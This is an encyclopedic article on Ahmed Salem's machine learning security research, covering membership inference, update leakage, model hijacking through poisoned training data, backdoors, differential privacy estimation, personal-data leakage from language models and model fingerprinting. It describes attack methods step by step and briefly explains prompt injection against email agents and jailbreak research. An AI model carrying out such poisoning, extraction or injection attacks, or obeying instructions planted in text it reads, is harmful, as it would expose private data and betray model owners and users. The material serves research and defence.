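# Ahmed Salem: machine learning security research from CISPA to Microsoft

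## Career, institutions and co-authors

Ahmed Salem is a computer scientist who studies the security and privacy of machine learning, in which programs learn tasks from examples. With a large and changing set of co-authors, he has developed ways to extract private data from machine learning models and to use models for purposes their owners never intended, as well as defences against both. He took his doctorate at Saarland University and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, both in Saarbrücken, Germany. He is now a Senior Researcher at the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), according to his Microsoft profile page, *Ahmed Salem*.

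Most of Salem's doctoral papers are about attacks on models that sort things into categories. After moving to Microsoft in 2022, Salem began measuring how much a model reveals about its training data. From late 2023, Salem worked increasingly on language models (the technology behind chatbots) and the assistants that companies build on them.

### From Saarbrücken to Microsoft

Salem's earliest listed work is in cryptography. CISPA's publication list, *Items where Author is "Salem, Ahmed"*, includes a 2016 master's thesis on a protocol to protect users of rating platforms from coercion. A 2019 journal article with Pascal Berrang, Mathias Humbert and Michael Backes is about searching biomedical data for similar patients while keeping the records private. His first reports on machine learning date from 2018, and nearly all his work since then has been on that subject.

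CISPA is a publicly funded German research centre for cybersecurity. It belongs to the Helmholtz Association, which runs the country's large national research centres, and its doctoral students take their degrees at nearby Saarland University. Backes, the centre's founding director, supervised Salem's doctorate, though much of the day-to-day guidance seems to have come from Yang Zhang, another CISPA researcher. In the doctoral thesis *Adversarial Inference and Manipulation of Machine Learning Models*, Salem (2022) thanks Zhang for help throughout the doctorate. Zhang also reviewed the thesis, alongside Backes and Emiliano De Cristofaro.

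During his doctorate, Salem arranged a three-month internship at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England. He announced it on his web page in an undated entry, listed between a technical report that went online in March 2020 and the acceptance of a paper for a 2021 conference. If the list is in chronological order, he announced the internship in 2020 or 2021.

Salem returned to Cambridge as a postdoctoral researcher in February 2022, according to CISPA's April 2022 news item *How attackers can hijack machine learning models*. The item presents his doctoral studies as finished, but he did not defend his thesis until 4 October 2022, eight months into the Microsoft job.

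It is a little unclear which part of Microsoft employed Salem. The company's profile lists his postdoctoral post at Microsoft Research, while his own page gives "Azure Research" in its introduction and "Microsoft Research" in its list of news. Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing business. According to Microsoft's job advertisement *Senior Researcher* (2025), Azure Research works on security, safety and privacy for Azure's users and has a team in Cambridge. Both names probably refer to one post, in a group that moved within the company while Salem was there, but neither page explains the difference.

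Neither page dates the move to MSRC either. MSRC was hiring for a new AI security team in July 2023, but that December *Maatphor* (Salem, Paverd and Köpf, 2023), a paper on attacks against language models, listed Salem's affiliation as Azure Research and only Andrew Paverd's as MSRC. Salem therefore most likely moved at the very end of 2023 or later. The two pages also don't name the city where he works now. Another Microsoft advertisement, *AI Security Researcher*, shows that MSRC has recruited in Cambridge, so he may have stayed there. But that advertisement is weak evidence because it was for a different job, and the location of his post remains unconfirmed.

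MSRC is the part of Microsoft that handles security flaws in the company's products. Microsoft's own engineers and independent researchers around the world send it thousands of reports a year, according to Microsoft (2026). Its staff check whether each flaw is real, decide how urgent it is and work with other teams to reduce the risk. One team in the centre analyses all the reported vulnerabilities in Microsoft's AI systems and develops new defences, according to a third Microsoft job advertisement, *Research Intern*. Researchers at MSRC can start from flaws already found in a product, rather than choosing a model and attacking it in the laboratory as a doctoral student does.

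### The systems he attacks and defends

A machine learning model begins as a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the model's outputs for a set of examples, the training data, come close to the right answers. Good examples are hard to get. Salem told CISPA in 2022 that training can take millions of data sets and that users increasingly pool theirs, and warned that "merging data from different sources carries risks." The risks include a contributor tampering with the shared data and the finished model revealing information about the people in it, since training data can include medical records, private messages and photographs of faces.

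A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels. It usually computes a confidence score for every label, and the scores add up to one. Given a photograph, it might return 0.90 for "cat", 0.07 for "fox" and 0.03 for "dog". These scores can be poor guides to how often the classifier is right, because ordinary training doesn't ensure that labels scored at 0.90 are correct nine times in ten. But the scores contain more information than the top label alone, and several of Salem's attacks depend on that extra information.

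Confidence scores matter so much because they are often all an attacker has to work with. Companies including Google, Amazon and Microsoft train models as a service. A customer uploads a data set, and the company trains a model and typically lets the customer use it only by sending inputs and reading outputs, which researchers call black-box access. In *SoK*, a paper that puts the field's many definitions of privacy attacks into a common form, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) point out that black-box access comes in degrees. Some services return a confidence score for each label, while some spam filters return only the top label, and a service can also limit the number of queries. With white-box access, the attacker can also inspect the model's parameters. A company that installs its model on customers' devices gives those customers white-box access.

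A classifier that labels 99 per cent of its training examples correctly but only 70 per cent of new ones has overfitted, meaning that part of what it learned applies only to the training examples. Overfitting makes the model less useful to its owner and also helps attackers. An overfitted model tends to give higher confidence scores on records from its training data than on others, and the difference can show that a particular person's record was in that data. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues mention a model trained on the clinical records of patients with an infectious disease. Anyone who learns that a person's record was used to train that model also learns the person's diagnosis.

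A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text and writes text in response to text. On its own it can do no more than write. An agent is an LLM with a connection to tools, such as a mailbox or a search engine, through which it can act. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the usual design as a loop:

1. A program sends the LLM the user's request, along with a description of the available tools.
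2. The LLM writes either an answer or a request to use a tool, including the details, such as the recipient of an email.
3. If the LLM has requested a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the LLM.
4. The loop repeats until the LLM writes a final answer for the user.

The LLM never accesses the mailbox directly. The surrounding program carries out or refuses each request, so a defender can add a check there. The results in the third step are dangerous because they put a stranger's email in the same conversation as the user's instructions, and the LLM may follow orders the stranger wrote in that email.

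### Co-authors

Ahmed Salem is a common name, so searches for his papers also return other people's. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as *Ahmed Salem 0001* to distinguish him from six numbered namesakes, among them an Amazon Web Services employee and a mathematician in Jeddah. The *Ahmed Salem* author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language processing research, lists papers that are clearly his alongside one on running questionnaires through LLMs. That paper is probably a namesake's, because its subject and co-authors have no connection with the rest of his work.

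Everything in Salem's dblp entry except his thesis has co-authors. As of September 2024, the entry listed fourteen conference papers. Backes and Zhang both co-authored eleven of them, and the other three, all from 2023, came from his work at Microsoft.

Salem begins his thesis, written at CISPA, by setting out who did what on each of its papers. The first paper, on working out whether a given record was in a model's training data, came from a discussion between Humbert and Zhang, who saw that an attack might not need the assumptions behind earlier ones. Salem and Zhang designed the attacks together, Salem designed the defences and ran the experiments, and Backes and Mario Fritz commented on the design and evaluation. Salem proposed the idea behind the second paper, on what an owner gives away by updating a model, and Zhang refined it into specific attacks. For the third, on hijacking a model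 for a task of the attacker's choosing, Salem had the idea and did the design and experiments alone, and Backes and Zhang helped with the writing. Over the three papers he moved from developing his colleagues' idea to proposing his own, a fairly ordinary progression for a doctoral student. This is Salem's own account, but his co-authors Backes and Zhang both reviewed the thesis.

At Microsoft, Salem joined researchers who relied more on mathematical definitions and proofs. His first paper with them appeared in June 2022, four months after he arrived. It estimates how well a training procedure satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output of a computation. *SoK* followed that December, with Salem and Santiago Zanella-Béguelin as corresponding authors. Its method comes from cryptography, where researchers define security as a game between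 an attacker and a challenger and prove how one game relates to another. Salem's doctoral papers mostly show that a particular attack works on particular models, while the Microsoft group wanted results that cover every attacker of a given kind, which are harder to obtain and need different tools.

The author lists give some idea of how the group divided its interests:

- **Shruti Tople and Zanella-Béguelin** worked on all three of the 2023 conference papers about data leakage.
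- **Boris Köpf** co-wrote *Maatphor* and two papers on information-flow control, a technique that labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness and allows or blocks actions according to the labels. The first of the two, from 2023, applies it to the data that goes into machine learning systems, and the second, from 2025, to agents. Six people, Salem among them, are authors of both.
- **Giovanni Cherubin** co-wrote *SoK* and has since worked with Salem mainly on attacks through text that an LLM reads.
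- **Paverd** appears in nearly all of these lines of work. Microsoft's *Andrew Paverd* gives his background as systems security, with a doctoral thesis on using secure hardware to protect privacy, and he now manages research at MSRC.

Mark Russinovich, another of Salem's collaborators, is chief technology officer and deputy chief information security officer of Azure. He is known for Sysinternals, a set of tools for examining what goes on inside Windows. He is an author of the 2025 paper on agents, and he and Salem have written together on jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to make an LLM produce what it was trained to refuse, and on ways to prove who owns a model. He also co-wrote *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025), about a public contest in which people tried to trick an email assistant. Salem was one of the contest's six core organisers, along with Sahar Abdelnabi, Aideen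 Fay, Benjamin Pannell, Paverd and Cherubin.

Salem kept publishing with the CISPA group after he left. Papers with Backes and Zhang came out in 2023 and 2024, and one on making agents malfunction appeared at a major language-processing conference in 2025. Salem was first author on his thesis papers, but he is listed last on three of these later papers, including one that extends model hijacking to models that generate text. Computer scientists often list whoever supervised the work last.

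The two groups have also begun to publish together. Salem, Paverd and Cherubin wrote a 2024 paper with Fritz, Fay and Abdelnabi on detecting when an LLM has drifted from its user's task. Like Salem, Abdelnabi had gone from a doctorate at CISPA, begun in 2019, to AI security research at Microsoft.

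## Doctoral research at CISPA on attacks against machine learning models

Salem's thesis examines attacks on a classifier when its owner trains it, when people use it and when the owner updates it with new data, with one paper on each stage. The experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used classifiers that are tiny by current standards. Researchers have since changed what they count as a successful attack, which matters most for the earliest paper, on classifiers in use.

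### Membership inference and ML-Leaks

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) were the first to do this to machine learning models, including classifiers they trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services.

An attacker needs to know how the target's confidence scores differ between records it trained on and records it didn't, but has no list of which records are which. Shokri and colleagues got round this with imitations of the target, called shadow models:

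1. The attacker splits some similar data in two and trains a shadow model on one half.
2. The attacker sends both halves through the shadow model and labels each set of scores "member" or "non-member", knowing which half it came from.
3. A second classifier, the attack model, learns to tell the two kinds of scores apart.
4. The attacker sends the record in question to the real target and passes the target's scores to the attack model, which gives the verdict.

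The original attack needed several shadow models with the same structure as the target model, a separate attack model for each label, and usually data from the same source as the target's. *ML-Leaks* (2018), which Salem, Zhang, Humbert and three co-authors presented at the NDSS security conference in 2019, drops these requirements one by one.

The paper's first attacker uses one shadow model and one attack model, and looks only at the three highest scores. On CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 categories, this attack had a precision of 0.95 (the share of flagged records that really were members) and a recall of 0.95 (the share of members it flagged). The older method, with ten shadow models and 100 attack models, got 0.95 and 0.94. Half the test records were members, so guessing would give about 0.5. The attacker didn't need to know the target's exact settings. Not knowing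 the target's classifier type was a bigger problem, and Salem and his co-authors had to train shadow models of three types and pool their scores.

Next they trained the shadow model on data unlike the target's. A shadow model that had learned to sort newsgroup posts by topic still produced an attack on the CIFAR-100 photograph classifier with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93. This can work because the attack model receives only three scores, not the post or photograph itself, and overfitted models of both kinds give similarly lopsided scores to their training examples. Some pairings failed completely, such as a shadow model for census records against a classifier for CIFAR-10, a similar photograph set with ten categories. The thesis's comparison of the attacks uses the best shadow data for each target, which a real attacker might not know how to choose.

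The simplest attacker trains no models and only checks whether the target's highest confidence score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the attacker sends the target random noise, which was almost certainly not in its training data. If only a tenth of 1,000 images of random pixels get a highest score above 0.80, the attacker makes 0.80 the threshold. When a photograph then scores 0.97 for "cat", 0.02 for "fox" and 0.01 for "dog", the attacker concludes that it was in the training data. If another photograph's highest score is 0.55, the attacker concludes that it wasn't. On most of the data sets, this attack did only slightly worse than the attacks with shadow models. But the attacker can't tell whether the model trained on a sharp, typical picture of a cat, which might score 0.97 either way.

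All three attacks depend on overfitting, and the CIFAR-100 classifier was an extreme case. It labelled practically all its training photographs correctly but only 22 per cent of new ones, which is better than the 1 per cent expected from guessing but too low for practical use. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained classifiers on the same photographs that labelled between 68 and 84 per cent of new ones correctly. The 0.95 figures therefore show how much a badly overfitted model leaks, and are a poor guide to how much a good one would. In Salem's own tests, a census classifier that did only 2 percentage points better on its training records than on new ones revealed almost nothing to the attacker.

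Both defences in *ML-Leaks* work by reducing overfitting. Dropout removes a random share of a neural network's connections (half in these tests) at each training step. On CIFAR-100, it cut the one-shadow-model attack's precision to 0.61 and its recall to 0.60, while the classifier's accuracy fell only from 0.22 to 0.21. Accuracy rose on more than half the data sets. The other defence, model stacking, also suits classifiers that aren't neural networks. It trains two models on separate parts of the data and a third on their outputs. Stacking protected the newsgroup classifier, where dropout had made no difference, but it often reduced accuracy more. Salem assumed that the attacker knew about the defence and built the shadow model the same way, which made the tests reasonably tough.

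*MemGuard* (2019), which Salem wrote with Jia, Backes, Zhang and Gong, adds noise to a model's confidence scores to mislead the attacker's classifier, without changing the model itself. It guarantees a limit on how far the noise can distort the scores. It beat existing defences in the paper's own tests. But it protects only the scores, and other researchers soon developed attacks that use only the predicted label. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues wrote that more advanced attacks had by then broken many defences that lacked a formal proof of privacy.

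### How researchers now judge membership inference

Carlini and colleagues also objected to the field's use of average accuracy to judge attacks. They compared two hypothetical attacks, one that identifies 0.1 per cent of users with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and another that is right 50.05 per cent of the time about anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first does anyone real harm. They therefore recommended fixing a very low false-positive rate, such as one in a thousand non-members wrongly flagged, and measuring the share of true members the attack finds.

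A simple threshold attack does badly on this test. The one Carlini and colleagues tried was right 60 per cent of the time overall, but among the 1 per cent of records it was surest about, only 48 per cent were members. Their own attack, LiRA, deals with the problem of the easy cat picture by judging each record against itself. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the record and some without, and computes a ratio:

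likelihood of the target's score if it trained on the record ÷ likelihood of that score if it did not

A score of 0.97 is strong evidence that the target model trained on the picture if shadow models that never trained on it typically score it at 0.60. If they also score it at 0.97, the ratio is close to one and the attacker learns nothing. Extra shadow models seemed useless in *ML-Leaks*, but they matter a good deal when the attack must keep false positives low.

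False positives are an even bigger problem when members are rare. An attack with a precision and recall of 0.95 on an even split of members and non-members wrongly flags about 5 per cent of the non-members. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates are members, the same attack finds 95 of them but also flags about 495 non-members, so roughly five in six of its positive results are wrong.

Even LiRA is less effective against well-trained classifiers. Jebreel and colleagues found that, at one false alarm per thousand non-members, it caught 10.3 per cent of members on CIFAR-10 with the original training method. Stronger measures against overfitting cut that to 2.7 per cent, and starting from a model already trained on other images cut it to 0.5 per cent. They also tested an attack that closely resembles Salem's simplest one, with one threshold for all records and no shadow models. It caught about 0.1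 per cent of members, no better than guessing, even on the overfitted classifiers.

The results are weaker again for LLMs, although most of these studies report a more forgiving measure called AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 language models of up to a billion parameters to run LiRA properly. It beat guessing, but AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models made the usual single pass through their data. Repetition makes the problem worse, as training a small model twice on half as much data raised the attack's AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

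Attacks that skip the shadow models need less computation but have done no better. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compares texts a model has already trained on with texts scheduled for later in the same training run. On models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, no attack did significantly better than guessing. The best attack in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which also covers later stages of training, reached 0.68, and curated mathematical data was the easiest kind to detect. Some earlier papers had reported about 0.8, but Hayes and colleagues point out that the non-members in those papers were newer documents, so the attacks may have detected differences between old and new text.

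*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives several reasons why membership inference is difficult against LLMs. A single text has little effect on a model trained on so many, and data similar enough to train shadow models is hard to assemble. Membership is also less clear-cut, because a text outside the training data may largely repeat one inside it. These difficulties do not show that an LLM's training data is secret. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well membership inference worked on a text and whether an attacker could extract it from the model.

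### Updates-Leak

Membership inference requires the attacker to have the record already. *Updates-Leak* (2019), which Salem and four co-authors presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2020, describes attacks meant to recover records the attacker has never had. Updating a model with new data slightly changes its scores for the same inputs, and those changes reveal information about the new data.

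The attacker sends the model the same 100 inputs before and after the update and subtracts one set of scores from the other. For a classifier with ten labels, this gives 1,000 differences. One neural network, the encoder, compresses them to 64 numbers, and another, the decoder, turns those into a guess about the new data. To train both networks, the attacker builds a shadow model and makes 10,000 copies of it, each updated with different data. This gives 10,000 sets of differences for which the attacker knows the new data.

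The paper has four attacks, which differ mainly in the decoder. These are the results on CIFAR-10, where "error" is the mean squared difference between the real and reconstructed images:

| What the attacker tries to recover | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The label of a single new record | 96% correct | 10% by guessing |
| The single new record itself | Error of 0.014 | 2.1 times as large for a random photograph with the same label |
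| The mix of labels among 100 new records | Most common label correct 29% of the time | About 10% by guessing |
| All 100 new records | Error of 0.036 | 1.2 times as large for typical photographs from the attacker's own data |

Recovering 100 images at once was the hardest part. Salem and his co-authors used a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Such generators tend to produce only a few kinds of image. To prevent this, the researchers scored the generator on how close its best match came to each real image, so it had to cover them all. The attacker then generates 20,000 images, sorts them into 100 clusters and keeps the image nearest the centre of each cluster.

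The label attack is convincing, but the reconstructions are less impressive. On CIFAR-10 they are blurry, with the right background colour and a rough shape. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using the average image of the right digit gave an error only 5.5 per cent larger than the full attack's. The setting also favoured the attacker. The owner updated the model with at most 100 records, all of them new, and an update with a single record is more a test of the principle than something companies do. The attacker also began with data like the target's, though that mattered less than one might expect. In a test on Instagram check-ins, label accuracy fell only from 0.97 to 0.89 when the attacker used Los Angeles data against a New York model.

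Adding random noise to the scores reduced the accuracy of the label attack on CIFAR-10 by 17 per cent but did not affect the reconstruction of 100 records. Salem suggested differential privacy as a stronger remedy, which would somewhat reduce the model's accuracy, but did not test it.

### Model hijacking

The last of the three papers, *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (2021), by Salem, Backes and Zhang, describes an attacker who interferes before training. Anyone who contributes to a shared data set can poison it, usually to make the finished model worse. Salem gave CISPA the example of an apple labelled "banana". A backdoor is a more selective attack that links a hidden sign, such as a white square in the corner of a picture, to an answer the attacker chooses. Salem had already worked on backdoors, including a version whose sign changes position and pattern.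 In model hijacking, the attacker uses poisoned data to teach the model a second task without making it worse at the first.

The owner could then be blamed for a service they don't know they are providing. Salem imagines an innocent image classifier that somebody secretly uses to recognise faces in pornographic films. He told CISPA that attackers could also make a model mass-produce toxic comments, although the attack in the paper works only on image classifiers. The owner also risks paying for the attacker's computing. The thesis puts the cost of hosting a model with Google in Europe at between $0.11 and $2.44 an hour, which is a small saving for the effort involved, so the blame looks like the more serious danger.

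Suppose the attacker wants a CIFAR-10 photograph classifier to read handwritten digits:

1. The attacker pairs the labels of the two tasks, so that "airplane", say, stands for 0 and "automobile" for 1.
2. A network called the Camouflager combines each digit with an ordinary photograph. The result looks like the photograph, but to another neural network its features resemble those of the digit.
3. The attacker slips these images into the training data under the paired labels, and the owner trains the model.
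4. To read a new digit, the attacker camouflages it, submits it and translates the answer back.

The Camouflager learns to minimize ‖c − p‖ + ‖F(c) − F(d)‖, where c is the camouflaged image, p the photograph, d the digit and F the features that an off-the-shelf network extracts. The first term keeps c close to the photograph, and the second keeps its features close to the digit's. Salem calls this the Chameleon attack. When the two tasks involve similar images, he also trains the Camouflager to move the features of c away from those of p, which he calls Adverse Chameleon.

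The hijacked classifier classified camouflaged digits with 99 per cent accuracy and photographs with 89.2 per cent, 0.5 points below a clean model. It gave random answers for digits without camouflage, so the owner would be unlikely to discover the hidden task by accident. The pairing of CIFAR-10 with CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, was harder for Adverse Chameleon. Its success rate was 73.7 per cent with one of them as the hidden task and less than 60 per cent with the other, but the thesis contradicts itself about which was which.

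To get these results, the attacker had to add 40,000 poisoned images to CIFAR-10's 50,000, making up 44 per cent of the final training set. For digits, 10,000 images (17 per cent) worked just as well, but one contributor would still struggle to supply that many unnoticed, especially as the camouflaged images have visible flaws. The hidden task also couldn't have more labels than the original one. Salem tried to get round this limit by sending the model two queries in a row, but the success rate fell below 30 per cent. A later attack, *CAMH* (2024), removes the limit.

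Salem told CISPA that defences against hijacking already exist but that they "often significantly reduce the function of the models". In his own experiment, he passed every image through a network that removes noise before it reached the classifier. Accuracy on the hidden digit task dropped to 11.1 per cent, about the level of guessing, but the model's accuracy on its intended task also fell by 37.2 per cent. Rejecting inputs that the model classified with unusually high or low confidence didn't work well either, because camouflaged and ordinary images overlapped too much. Salem doesn't expect differential privacy to stop hijacking. He proposes combining different defences at different stages of a model's life.

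## Measuring data leakage and proving model ownership

In his first papers at Microsoft, Salem helped define data leakage precisely and measure it. He later worked on a test that lets an owner show that a model running on someone else's servers is a stolen copy.

### Privacy games

A privacy game turns a worry about a model into an experiment that somebody wins or loses. A challenger trains a model and keeps one fact about it secret, and an adversary tries to work out that fact. The rules fix what the adversary may see and what counts as winning. The main example in *SoK*, by Salem and colleagues, is membership inference:

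1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some larger population of records.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin and hides the result.
3. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the population.
4. The challenger trains a model on the training set.
5. The adversary receives the model and the record, and also knows the training method, the population and the size of the training set.
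6. The adversary guesses heads or tails, and wins if the guess is right.

The adversary's score, called the advantage, is 2 × (probability of winning) − 1. Guessing wins half the time and so scores 0, while an adversary who wins 60 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.2.

Small changes to the rules change what the score means. Here the record is chosen at random, so the score measures the risk to a typical person. If the adversary chooses it, the score measures the risk to the most vulnerable people, such as a patient with a very unusual history. Other changes introduce mistakes. Carlini and colleagues' version of the game, for example, draws the tails record only from outside the training set. Suppose half the population consists of identical records. That common record is almost certainly in the training set, so it almost never comes up on tails. An adversary who answers "heads" only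 for that record therefore has an advantage of nearly 0.5 without looking at the model.

The paper covers four other attacks in the same way. In attribute inference, the adversary fills in a missing detail of a record, and in reconstruction, the adversary recovers a whole record. Property inference reveals a fact about the data as a whole, such as the proportion of women. In the last, which Salem and colleagues call differential privacy distinguishability, the adversary chooses two data sets that differ in one record and works out which one the model was trained on.

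To relate two games, the researchers looked for a reduction, a way to turn any successful attack in one game into a successful attack in the other. For example, if every membership inference attack can be turned into a distinguishing attack, then a model that resists distinguishing attacks must also resist membership inference. Where no reduction exists, they proved it with a counterexample that is secure in one game but vulnerable in the other. They found either a reduction or a counterexample for every pair of the five games, in both directions.

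A model that resists distinguishing attacks also resists all the other attacks except property inference. For example, hiding each patient's record does not hide the fact that most of the patients smoke. A model can also resist membership inference and still be open to reconstruction, because the reconstruction game gives the adversary all the other training records and the membership game does not. This result is less obvious, since anyone who rebuilds a record would seem to know that it was in the training data.

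Some of the reductions are too weak to be very useful. One turns a membership attack into a reconstruction attack but divides the advantage by the number of possible records. For photographs, that number is so large that the reduction guarantees almost no advantage.

### Estimating differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a limit on how well anyone can do in the distinguishing game. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, taken in either order, and any set O of possible models:

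Pr[training on D′ gives a model in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D gives a model in O] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the odds of any outcome, and δ (delta) is a small probability, often 1 in 100,000, added to that limit. Smaller values mean more privacy. At ε = 4, a common choice in practice, an outcome can be about 55 times as likely with one data set as with the other, so an adversary could in principle win the distinguishing game 98 per cent of the time.

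Real attacks usually do much worse than that, because the guarantee also covers adversaries who can watch and tamper with the training. Owners who rely on the guarantee alone may therefore add more noise than they need, which makes the model less accurate. In *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022) instead run an attack and estimate the privacy loss from its errors. Salem is one of the paper's nine authors.

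Suppose the attacker has to say whether a model trained on D or D′. The false-positive rate (FPR) is how often the attacker answers D′ when the truth is D, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is how often the attacker answers D when the truth is D′. Let O be all the models for which the attacker answers D′. The definition then becomes 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, which rearranges to:

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR)

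With an FPR of 0.05, an FNR of 0.40 and δ close to zero, ε is at least ln(0.60/0.05) = ln 12, or about 2.5. Swapping the two error rates gives a second bound of about 0.9, and the larger bound applies. This attack would disprove an owner's promise of ε = 1, but it could not confirm a promise of ε = 3, because a better attack might raise the bound above 3. *MCMC for Bayesian estimation of Differential Privacy from Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) warns that treating one attack as the strongest possible can make an estimate overconfident.

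The error rates are also uncertain because they come from a limited number of trials, each of which normally requires training a new model. In one example with 200 trials, the attacker makes 25 false positives and 35 false negatives, each out of 100. The usual approach calculates a plausible range for each error rate separately, then takes the lowest and highest ε that any combination allows. The resulting 90 per cent interval, from 0.295 to 1.489, is wider than necessary because both rates are unlikely to be at the ends of their ranges at once.

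The Bayesian method calculates how probable each pair of error rates is, given the results, and adds up the probabilities of the pairs compatible with each value of ε. For the same 200 trials, it gives a narrower interval, from 0.522 to 1.268. In tests on image and text classifiers, with 1,000 trials each, its intervals were 34 to 40 per cent narrower than the standard method's. In a simulation, it needed about 500 trials instead of 1,500 to estimate ε to within 0.15.

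Some of the intervals are still too wide to be useful. For a text classifier with a guarantee of ε = 4, the standard method gave an interval from zero to infinity and the Bayesian one gave 0.22 to 7.0, which still extends well past the guarantee. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of records. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a guarantee of ε = 10, it was at most 0.17 for typical photographs, but between 0.15 and 6.4 for the most exposed ones.

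The experiments used 6,666 models and about 10,000 hours on graphics processors. To reduce the computation, the researchers tried testing many records on each model. Testing up to 100 records per model hardly changed the estimates for differentially private models, but the shortcut underestimated leakage in ordinary models.

### Personal data in language models

Differential privacy usually protects single records, but the same fact can appear in many of them. If ten people's emails mention Jane Doe's cancer, removing one email makes little difference, so a model can satisfy the guarantee and still reveal the diagnosis. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) measured how often models leak this kind of personal information. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on cases from the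 European Court of Human Rights, emails from the energy company Enron, and Yelp reviews of healthcare providers.

The paper separates three attacks by what the attacker already knows. These are the results for GPT-2-Large on the court cases, with and without differential privacy at ε = 8:

| Attack | What the attacker has | Success without protection | Success at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Black-box access only | 23% of the personal data recovered | 3% |
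| Reconstruction | Also a training sentence with the name blanked out | 18% of names correct | 1% |
| Inference | Also a list of 100 candidates that includes the right one | 70% correct | 8% |

To test extraction, the researchers had the model write about four million tokens (words or parts of words) from an empty prompt. About 30 per cent of the personal data it produced was real. At ε = 8, extraction still recovered about 2 per cent of the personal data in the Enron emails and 5 to 7 per cent in the Yelp reviews. Data that appeared twice as often in the training set leaked about twice as often. Some details that appeared only once leaked from the unprotected models, but none did from the protected ones.

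The largest gain over earlier work was in reconstruction. The older attack gave the model the words before the blank and had it continue the text. The new attack generates 64 samples from the model, tries each name they contain in the blank and keeps the one that makes the whole sentence most probable, so it also uses the words after the blank. On the Enron emails, it raised the success rate against GPT-2-Medium from 0.67 to 7.26 per cent. On the court cases, it succeeded about three times as often as the older attack.

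Scrubbing, which means deleting personal data before training, reduced extraction and reconstruction to zero. That result overstates how well scrubbing works, because the researchers used the same software to delete personal data and to detect leaks, so they couldn't count anything the software missed. Scrubbing lowered the AUC of membership inference only from 0.96 to 0.82, while differential privacy lowered it to 0.5, the level of guessing. Lukas and colleagues recommend using both, though the combination made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

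GPT-2 is now old, and researchers disagree about how much of this leakage is memorization. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested multilingual models of up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages. Given the text that came before an email address in the training data, the largest model completed the address about 1 per cent of the time. In most of these cases the text already contained much of the answer, such as the person's name, and without such clues the success rate fell to nearly zero.

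This objection applies less to Lukas and colleagues, who excluded any personal data that GPT-2 could already produce or guess before fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues also tested only what models learn in their original training. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open model, on medical conversations with invented personal details. An attacker who knew only a patient's name found the right email address among the top 50 guesses in 15.85 per cent of cases, the right city in 15.74 per cent and the right date of birth in 0.19 per cent. Some of the successes are probably lucky guesses, since an email address often contains the person's name and a list of 50 cities covers many people. A date of birth is much harder to guess. Knowing something about the patient's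 symptoms or background could make the attack considerably more successful.

Other results are harder to explain as guesswork. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes prompting GPT-J-6B, another older model, 5,000 times with only a blank email header. On average, its replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its training data, even though the prompt included no name from which to guess an address.

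Attackers with more than black-box access can extract more personal data. In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) made models produce much more of it by shifting their internal calculations in a particular direction, which anyone can do with a downloaded model. A hosted model may also be at risk if customers can fine-tune it. According to *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning access can increase the leakage of personal data from a model's original training.

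### Chain & Hash

A company that suspects a rival of running a stolen copy of its LLM usually has only black-box access to the suspect model. In *Hey, That's My Model!* (2024, published at ICLR 2026), Russinovich, Cai and Salem propose planting a fingerprint in the model before release. The fingerprint is a set of secret questions to which the model gives unusual but fixed answers. It is in effect a harmless backdoor, a technique that Salem had used for attacks in his doctoral research and now used to protect a model's owner.

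The method, Chain & Hash, works like this:

1. The owner writes ten questions, either strings of random tokens or ordinary sentences that users are unlikely to type, and a list of 256 short answers such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
2. For each question, the owner feeds that question, the full set of questions and the list of answers into a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text.
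3. The last byte of that number, a value from 0 to 255, picks the answer from the list.
4. The owner fine-tunes the model to give those answers.
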